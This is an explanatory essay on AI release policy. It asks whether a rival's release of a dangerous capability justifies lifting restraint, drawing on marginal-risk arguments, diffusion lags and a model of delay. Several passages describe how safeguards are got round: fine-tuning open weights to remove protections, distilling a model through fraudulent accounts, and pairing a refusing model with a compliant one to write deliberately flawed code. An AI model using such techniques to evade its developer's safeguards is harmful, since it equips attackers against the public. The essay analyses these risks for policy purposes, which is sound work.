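# Whether one developer's release of a restricted AI capability frees others to release theirs

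## What does it mean for one release to lift restraint on others?

AI developers sometimes keep a model, a feature or a research finding from the general public because of the harm it could enable. They may publish nothing, publish only a part, admit only selected users, or add safeguards that make harmful use slower or harder, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and user vetting. This restraint is voluntary, and it becomes harder to maintain when someone else releases something comparable.

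In the spring of 2026, Anthropic explained in its technical report on its Claude Mythos Preview model that the jump in the model's capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. By mid-May, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, and found a similar level of cyberattack capability, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Because GPT-5.5 was generally available, as Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Anthropic had to decide again whether to restrict Mythos Preview.

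On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company gave new safeguards as its reason, not OpenAI's release. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system hands the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said when it first previewed the Mythos class that wider access would depend on such safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. People tend to ask three different questions at once when they ask whether OpenAI's release lifted Anthropic's restraint, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

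### Three questions in one

The order of releases can't show whether one developer released because another had. According to The Decoder, AISI regards cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. Several companies make that progress at about the same time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above either trend. Two companies progressing at a similarly fast pace may release similar models a few weeks apart without either influencing the other. Showing influence would require evidence that the later developer would otherwise have held back for longer.

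How much harm a later release adds to what would have happened anyway depends on what attackers could already get. If they have a substitute, meaning another model, tool or text that gives a particular user an adequate version of the same capability, one more source may change little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates the added risk as minimal for models that merely replicate what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

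The third question is whether the later developer is justified in releasing, and the answers to the other two don't settle it. A company that follows a rival for fear of losing customers may add a great deal of harm. Another may add almost none and still do wrong, if it had promised its users or a government that it would hold back. A release can also add some harm and still be right, because it helps defenders more than attackers. Several developers have nevertheless tied permission to what their rivals do, through competitor clauses in their published safety policies. These clauses let them lower their safeguards if another developer has a comparable model with weaker ones.

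### What a developer can disclose

"Release" covers several kinds of disclosure. The table runs from the least to the most.

| What becomes public | What outsiders gain | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| That the thing is possible | A reason to believe that their own attempt could succeed | Any idea of how well it works, or how |
| The result | Scores, demonstrations, samples of output | The recipe |
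| The method | A recipe | The data, computing power and skill to follow it |
| Hosted access | Use of the finished model on the developer's servers | The model itself, and whatever uses the developer blocks |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself, to run and alter | Suitable hardware, and often the training data and code |

For most people, the release of Mythos Preview stopped at the level of results. Anthropic described the model's abilities in a 244-page report and, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes, had never before published such a report without also selling the model. Anthropic later disclosed, as Axios reported, that Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. Readers learn from this that such an exploit can be written, and roughly how fast, but are no closer to writing one. Members of Project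 Glasswing, the consortium Anthropic had assembled to harden existing software, could use the model itself. The same model can therefore be at different levels for different people, and it can move up the levels over time, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did in a staged release.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the bottom two rows more finely. Hosted access can mean an app, a programming interface that lets other software send requests, or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further for one's own purposes). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. A developer can publish them alone, with data and code under a restrictive licence, or with everything else and no restrictions.

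Moving from hosted access to released weights is the largest step because it is the only one a developer can't undo. With hosted access, the developer can monitor users and stop them. Anthropic by default requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its product page for a later model in the series. According to notices on the same page, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government approved. Nobody could have withdrawn or selectively restored an open-weight model, since anyone can download its weights. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which puts off many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people will have kept a copy or will find one elsewhere. Those people can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on harmful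 examples.

Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past hosted safeguards at a high rate, but the developer can repair those safeguards and tighten access again. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI still used that control in November 2026, when it offered its GPT-6 Cyber model at first only to a small number of approved customers.

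This is why "it's already public" can be true at one level and false at the next. After Anthropic published its report, the public knew that a model could do these things, but the model itself stayed private. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the public could use a comparable model hosted by OpenAI, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had put in place. That release is some precedent for hosting another model with similar safeguards, but a poor precedent for putting weights online.

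The claim can also fail when the level is the same. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts something as a substitute only if it is adequate for a specified capability, and notes that a model might replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. In AISI's test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network, which only Mythos had done before, but the network had no active defences. Whether a model is a substitute also depends on who is using it. Schneier links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that does as well as Mythos if the user supplies more scaffolding, meaning the surrounding instructions and tools. A skilled attacker may well be able to use that model in place of Mythos, but a novice probably can't.

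Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of this because they share the same underlying model. That model has been public since June 2026, but its full hacking ability has not.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Most of the dispute about harm comes from measuring it in two different ways. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, whoever causes it. Marginal risk is the harm that one release adds compared with some baseline situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), gives a practical reason why developers prefer the marginal measure. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence on them is thin, so nobody can estimate a model's absolute risk well, but a comparison can be informative even when both risks are uncertain.

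Take some invented figures. With no AI at all, criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year. Developer A releases a model and the number rises to 150. Developer B then releases a comparable model, and it rises to 155, because a few criminals find B's model easier to use. The absolute risk is now 155 attacks a year. What B has added depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Attacks a year in that situation | What B's release seems to add |
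|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 55 |
| The models of a fixed past date, say 2023 | 105 | 50 |
| B's own previous model, when it was the best available | 125 | 30 |
| A's current model | 150 | 5 |

All four figures are correct, but only the last compares B's release with what would have happened if B had not released. Even that comparison assumes that A's model stays on the market and that B's choice doesn't affect what A and others do next. The other three measure how much AI has changed the world since some earlier point, and B caused only part of that change. Each developer's contribution also depends on who releases first. If B had released first, B would have added about 50 attacks and A about 5, even though the two models would be the same.

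Risk assessments use different baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how every step of an attack scenario would go without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. The paper notes that this works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because a world without AI has no equivalent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

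The competitor baseline is unusual. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. European transport law does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a newcomer to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, a standard others have already met. An AI developer that compares itself with its laxest rival can use the comparison to justify lowering its own safety standards.

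A baseline that moves with the market can also hide a rise in total risk. Suppose that developers C, D and E follow B, and that each adds 5 attacks. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 5, while the total has gone from 150 to 170. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the danger that absolute risk will rise across the industry undetected. The figure of 5 may also change after release, at least for open weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison made on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because others can keep modifying the model and further weaken its protections.

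### The case for lifting restraint, and the case against

If everyone who wants to do harm can already get an adequate version of the capability, a developer that keeps withholding it stops none of them. The developer loses revenue, and its honest customers go without a useful tool.

Commey extends this argument by pointing out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to it. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a foreign release, or distil a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted model's answers. A small organisation that defends its own network can often do none of this. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year, about 39% of these adversaries and 50% of the defenders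 would still be without one, so an immediate release would newly equip a larger share of the defenders. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, and Commey says they don't make release the better choice. Opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other route, would gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

The opposing view is that developers who would release a capability as soon as a rival did were never exercising restraint. Holding a capability back is easiest while no rival sells it. Once a rival does, holding back starts to cost real money, and a policy that lapses at that point binds a developer only while it is cheap to follow. If every developer has such a policy, then, as Williams and colleagues put it, the least responsible of them sets the baseline for the industry.

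*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the moral version bluntly. In its example, a laboratory has such poor security that its virus research has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its director learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Nobody would think the second laboratory's carelessness makes the first's acceptable. The post adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%.

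The author concedes in a footnote that simply adding the risks together overstates the total, because a second system can't cause a catastrophe that the first has already caused, and because developers who use similar technology will tend to succeed or fail together. A commenter on the post gave an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28%, compared with 86.4% if there were only two developers, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Someone who accepts the argument for lifting restraint could conclude that the third developer's abstention would reduce the risk very little. The author would rather all three coordinated and did not build such an AI.

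## What does a first release spread to others, and how fast?

The case for lifting restraint assumes that others already have the capability or will have it soon. A first release can help them get it by proving that it is possible, drawing attention to it, revealing the method, letting rivals train on the model's answers, giving thieves something worth stealing, or putting the weights online. Followers always have to supply something themselves, and how long they take depends on what they already have.

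### Ideas, attention and data

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his typology, lists several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone merely points to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known".

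When Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had written an exploit for a flaw in the Windows kernel, others learned that a model could do this but did not get the exploit. Software companies can unintentionally spread dangerous data when they publish a security fix, because the fix shows where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

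A later release can create an attention hazard even if the information was already public, because it can bring that information to more people's notice. A technique may sit for years in the appendix of an obscure paper where hardly anyone who would misuse it will look. If a well-known company then demonstrates it at a product launch, many more people will try it, even though the company has added no new ideas or data. The argument that the information was already out is stronger after a famous first release, which has already drawn most of the attention.

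### What followers still have to supply

Proof that something is possible mostly helps those who were nearly able to do it themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put real effort into it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Those laboratories already had computers, data and experienced staff, and the news is of little use to someone who has none of these.

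A published method saves a follower some of the research. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But as Epoch AI points out, even a company that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would still need a new training run, which might take three months. Most companies take longer to understand it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out. Part of what they lack is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down, such as how to tell why a large training run is failing. It spreads when researchers change employers or talk to each other.

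Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, requires access to the finished model but no published method. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

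The copy is usually weaker than the original, especially if it is much smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a test of competition mathematics. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 distilled from R1 scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A follower that wants broad reasoning ability probably also has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This takes computing power and specially built training tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't remove it.

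The savings can be much larger for someone who wants only one narrow capability, as a person seeking a particular dangerous skill may. But the first developer has some control over what others can distil. Nobody can train on its dangerous answers if its filters reliably block them, and most rivals can't collect any answers if it admits only selected customers. Restricting hosted access therefore slows imitators as well as direct misuse.

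Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without training it or being monitored by the developer. The thief must get past the developer's security, and then needs suitable hardware and people who can run the model. Unless the thief publishes the weights, the theft gives the capability to one more actor, while an open-weight release gives it to everyone who can run the model.

Users of open weights also need hardware to run them, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. But people can rent computers, and smaller models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Some tasks require more than a model. Someone who gets good advice about a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practice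 at handling them.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered hosted access to the model, but did not release the weights. In 2022, Ben Cottier studied what followed in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, using case studies of nine models, including GPT-3.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published the first successful replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, and let researchers download it subject to approval. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded. In November 2022, 30 months after the paper, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

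DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not discovered how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models would bring gains. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and its earlier work on scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size, data and computing power), anyone else would have taken about six months to make either discovery. His 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months.

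Most others had read the same papers but couldn't afford to act on them. The main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Cottier roughly estimated that computing for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training data. He was 85% confident that the only groups to publicly build such models in those two years were companies that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or partnerships that included such a company. No academic group, very small company or state laboratory had done so alone.

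The cost fell quickly all the same, as Cottier's central estimates show:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The total cost of GPT-3 is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from $15 million to $130 million. Better chips explain part of the fall in cost, and published insights and open-source software also made the work easier. A developer with more money for computing could have managed with less skill. With about $2 million, it would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have made more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

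Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of similar models more than anything else, including sponsored computing power and open-source training tools. This is good evidence that Bostrom's idea and attention hazards matter in practice. Cottier also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software and details of the method spread first and make the main model easier to build. A developer that publishes all of these but withholds its weights still helps its followers a great deal.

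Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months later. Both companies seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thinks the delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he didn't estimate by how much.

Running such a model was far easier than building one. After the releases of Meta's model and BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download, Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run one independently. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM took a day and about $240 of computing, after up to three months of setup by a very good computer science graduate. The same output from OpenAI's hosted GPT-3 cost about $4,000 and required almost no skill. An attacker with little skill might therefore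 have preferred the hosted model, even though it was more expensive and OpenAI could cut off access.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, Cottier warned that later state-of-the-art models might spread differently. Followers have since become much faster.

### How far open-weight models trail now

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

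The lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those resamples. This is a generous test, and the lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to be higher than the older leader's. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

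The true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models take to reach a given score after a closed model first does. The lag is roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure could be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

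All of these measurements show how long ago the best models first reached the level that open models have reached now. A developer deciding whether to withhold its newest model also needs to know how long others will take to match it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), estimates both. It puts Kimi K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on Epoch's index. But if Moonshot and Z.ai keep improving at their recent pace, it projects that they will match Mythos Preview only in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after Anthropic announced it. This projection is an extrapolation, and the score for Mythos Preview is itself an estimate, but it suggests that the wait for a withheld model can be nearly twice the usually quoted lag.

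### Why the average may not hold for one dangerous capability

Followers catch up faster in some skills than in others. scaling01 found Kimi K3 ahead of every other model at designing web pages and level with the best at writing efficient code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay closest to the leading models in coding, where developers can train on public code and check automatically whether an answer works.

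Measurements of hacking capabilities don't fit that reasoning very well. It implies that they should spread quickly too, since an exploit either works or doesn't. But in October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, longer than the four-month average lag it found for capabilities in general. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months.

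The gap between open and closed models may be much smaller for some dangerous knowledge than it is on average. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, its frontier closed model, on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in dangerous biology. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b was more than 6 points behind. Someone who relied on the general score would have underestimated how much of this knowledge the open model had.

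Averages also hide sudden jumps. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to replicate GPT-4's capability, while DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after o1-preview. Nobody can know in advance which case a new dangerous capability will resemble. AISI says its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

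Outsiders may not know whether a new model has caught up on the restricted capability. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry.

### What a few months are worth

People who argue for lifting restraint can point to how short these lags have become. If open-weight models will have the capability within six months, a developer that holds back gives up revenue to delay access by six months at most.

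Forecasts of a longer lead can also look out of date quickly, even when they may still hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But a model can do well on general benchmarks and still lag at hacking, so Kimi K3's benchmark results don't refute Amodei's estimate. Epoch later estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months, which is consistent with the lower end of his range.

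The value of a six-month delay depends on what people do with it. Software companies can find and fix many flaws in that time if they have access to the restricted model. Six months helps much less against a biological threat, where the defence may be a new vaccine or better ventilation in public buildings. It also matters who gets the capability during the delay. DeepMind matched GPT-3 long before the public could download anything comparable, and another careful company with a dangerous model is a much smaller problem than thousands of anonymous users with it.

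How fast a capability spreads also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. Epoch AI notes that Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason, while Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer open models. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights, the measured lag would grow even if their models kept improving at the same rate. Predictions that a capability will soon be everywhere therefore depend partly on whether other developers will hold back their models.

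Once comparable weights are online, withholding a model no longer delays access to the capability for people who can run those weights. Before then, a developer that releases its model because it expects others to catch up may help them do so sooner, since rivals can start distilling the model as soon as they have access to it.

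## How much misuse does a second release add?

A developer that withholds its model may still delay misuse by people who can't run the comparable weights a rival has already put online. How much misuse a release would add depends on who those people are and what they could get without the developer's model.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, raised this question for AI research. OpenAI had recently held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and other researchers had objected that malicious actors could easily build their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call it "counterfactual possession" when an attacker would acquire the knowledge even if nobody published it, for instance by discovering it independently or hearing of it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less a publication adds. Attackers also have to be able to use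 what they read, so publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves.

Who is in the zone depends on what the developer releases. A new insight helps strong researchers who had nearly reached it. Code helps people with less skill, since experts could have written it from the paper. Weights help people who couldn't pay for training. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. A state disinformation agency may well have had researchers who could build their own GPT-2, but many other wrongdoers had neither the talent nor the computing power.

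Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should ignore both points when deciding whether to publish, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Ignoring these points would give the wrong estimate of harm, because the eleventh release of the same thing adds less than the first. But it is more defensible as a rule for making decisions, since it stops each group from using the others as an excuse. Commey, who wants to estimate the harm, does count rivals' releases.

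### A formula for delay

Commey's model divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic misusers act only if access is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software and networks.

While the developer withholds its model, members of group *i* find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ_i (lambda) per year. The average wait is 1/λ_i years, so someone with a rate of 2 waits half a year on average. Commey assumes that the rate is constant, so a person who has searched for a year without success is as likely to find a substitute in the next month as a person who has just started. The chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λ_i·t), where e is about 2.718.

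In the model, people who already have a substitute gain nothing from a release. People who don't have one gain the full usefulness of the capability to their group, which Commey writes as q_i. On average, then, an immediate release adds this much capability to a group by time *t*, compared with withholding:

q_i × e^(−λ_i·t)

If a capability is equally useful to two groups, releasing it adds more to the group that is slower to find substitutes (Commey, Proposition 2).

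If an adversary has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add, because the adversary needs only the first that works. Suppose theft had a rate of 0.5 a year, distillation 0.3 and foreign releases 0.15. Each route alone would take at least two years on average, but their combined rate would be 0.95 a year, so the first success would take about 1.05 years on average.

At Commey's baseline rates, 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders still have no substitute after one year. A release then adds 39% of the full uplift for the adversaries and 50% for defenders. It adds nearly all of the uplift for opportunists, whose rate is close to zero. Commey also assumes that the capability is a little more useful to sophisticated adversaries (a q of 1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which brings the two shares closer together,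 at 0.43 and 0.47.

### Adding a rival's release

Commey lists a competitor's release among the routes to a substitute but doesn't calculate its effect separately. To illustrate that effect with invented rates, suppose a rival has just released a comparable model, which gives sophisticated adversaries a new route with a rate of 2, defenders one with a rate of 1, and opportunists one with a rate of 0.2. The adversaries' total rate is now 2.95, and e^(−2.95) is about 0.05.

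| Group | Added after one year, no rival release | Added after three months, with rival release | Added after one year, with rival release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Opportunistic misusers | nearly 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The figures are shares of the full uplift to each group. After a year, the later release adds almost nothing for the sophisticated adversaries, most of whom would have found a substitute anyway, but it still adds 0.82 for the opportunists. A prior release can therefore eliminate nearly all the harm that a later one would add through one group while barely reducing the harm it adds through another.

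The total added harm depends on which group would do most of the damage. A hypothetical capability might cause 100 units of harm if every misuser had it. If sophisticated adversaries would cause 90 of those units and opportunists 10, the later release adds about 13 units after a year. If the shares are reversed, it adds about 74. The argument that others already have the capability is therefore much stronger for attacks that only a few skilled groups can carry out than for abuse that thousands of amateurs would commit if it were easy.

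Something like this happened with sexual images of real people made without their consent. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for judging how much risk open-weight models add. An assessor names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

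Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two examples. Attackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models to find them, so they judged the added risk to be low. That judgement was about the models of early 2024. Epoch AI has since reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can write working exploits.

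People also had older ways to make fake intimate images. They had long used Photoshop, and a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found that open models added considerable risk. Photoshop required image-editing skill, but once someone had fine-tuned an open model to depict a particular person and made that version available, people without that skill could use it.

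The same example shows that a prior release can eventually leave little harm for a later one to add through amateurs as well. Many of these image models run on a phone or laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Another image model would add much less harm than the first ones did, unless it were easier to use or made more convincing pictures.

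Treating a rival's release as one more rate is a simplification that, strictly speaking, Commey's assumptions don't allow. He assumes that people acquire substitutes independently of each other, but a public release reaches everyone on the same day. Groups with hardware and staff ready could be running the rival's weights within days, so 0.48 after three months is probably too high for them. Waiting won't help people who can't run the weights at all, so 0.82 is too low for them.

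A single rate also hides differences within a group. If half of the sophisticated adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 4 and the other half never found any, their average rate would be 2, and the formula would give 0.14 for the effect of a release after one year. The true figure would be 0.51, nearly all of it from the half that had no other route. Anyone who estimates an average rate from the fastest and most visible attackers will understate what a release adds.

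### Would misusers use the other model?

The invented rate of 0.2 for opportunists needs some justification, because they could in principle use the rival's public model instead. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a developer to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding misuse, even when the two models are equally capable. Misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. These conditions apply only to misuse, since accidents also increase with the number of people using a risky model.

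There is little evidence on what misusers know about models' capabilities. Williams and colleagues argue that developers might not disclose a model's dangerous capabilities, so an attacker might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one. If the famous model's developer then lowers its safeguards, that attacker is more likely to succeed. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how misusers choose models. The problem should be greatest when the first release came from an obscure developer and the later one comes from a well-known one. Moonshot's published benchmarks for Kimi K3, for example, did not show whether the model was good at hacking.

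Other people can do the searching for opportunists, though. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, who don't alter weights and rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round safeguards, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and puts the altered version online, an ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove them. The rate of misuse by opportunists would largely depend on how soon after a release this happens and how many of them then hear of it.

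Switching costs vary even more. The price of running a model doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. Commey cites AISI's estimates for one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, it would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices leave out the labour of running an attack, and AISI didn't buy access to the open models from their developers, so its actual costs may have differed. But the estimates suggest that an attacker who moved from a closed model to an open one would often save money.

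Hardware is a greater obstacle for someone who wants to run the model privately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3, but the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good home computer. A misuser can also rent access to an open model from a hosting company, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the company knows which models its customers are running and could moderate their use. Someone who avoids hosting companies for that reason needs hardware and skill. For someone without either, a closed hosted model may still be the easiest option, as GPT-3 was in 2022.

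Williams and colleagues think switching to another developer's model is probably easy in most cases. That seems right for experts and for small open models, but it is much less clear for an amateur who already has an account with one company and would have to set up a very large model from another.

The third condition has the most direct evidence against it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied. The strong model did the hard but harmless parts of a task, and the weak model did the easy but harmful parts. One task was to write programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded about 43% of the time. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time.

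The researchers also had each model do both parts of the task alone, and these two models succeeded about 3% of the time or less. The gain therefore came from combining the models, not just from dividing up the work. The gain varied a good deal between pairs. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, but that of the similar Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. The percentages are rough because one AI model wrote the test questions and another graded the answers. Developers have also long since replaced all of these models. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models improved, since in their tests a better model on either side of the pair usually raised the success rate.

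In Commey's formula, an earlier release can only reduce the misuse a later one adds, but the experiment shows that it can also increase it. The strong model produced nothing harmful itself, but became useful for misuse because a weak, compliant model was already available. A developer could therefore release a model that refuses every harmful request and still add to the harm people can do with older models.

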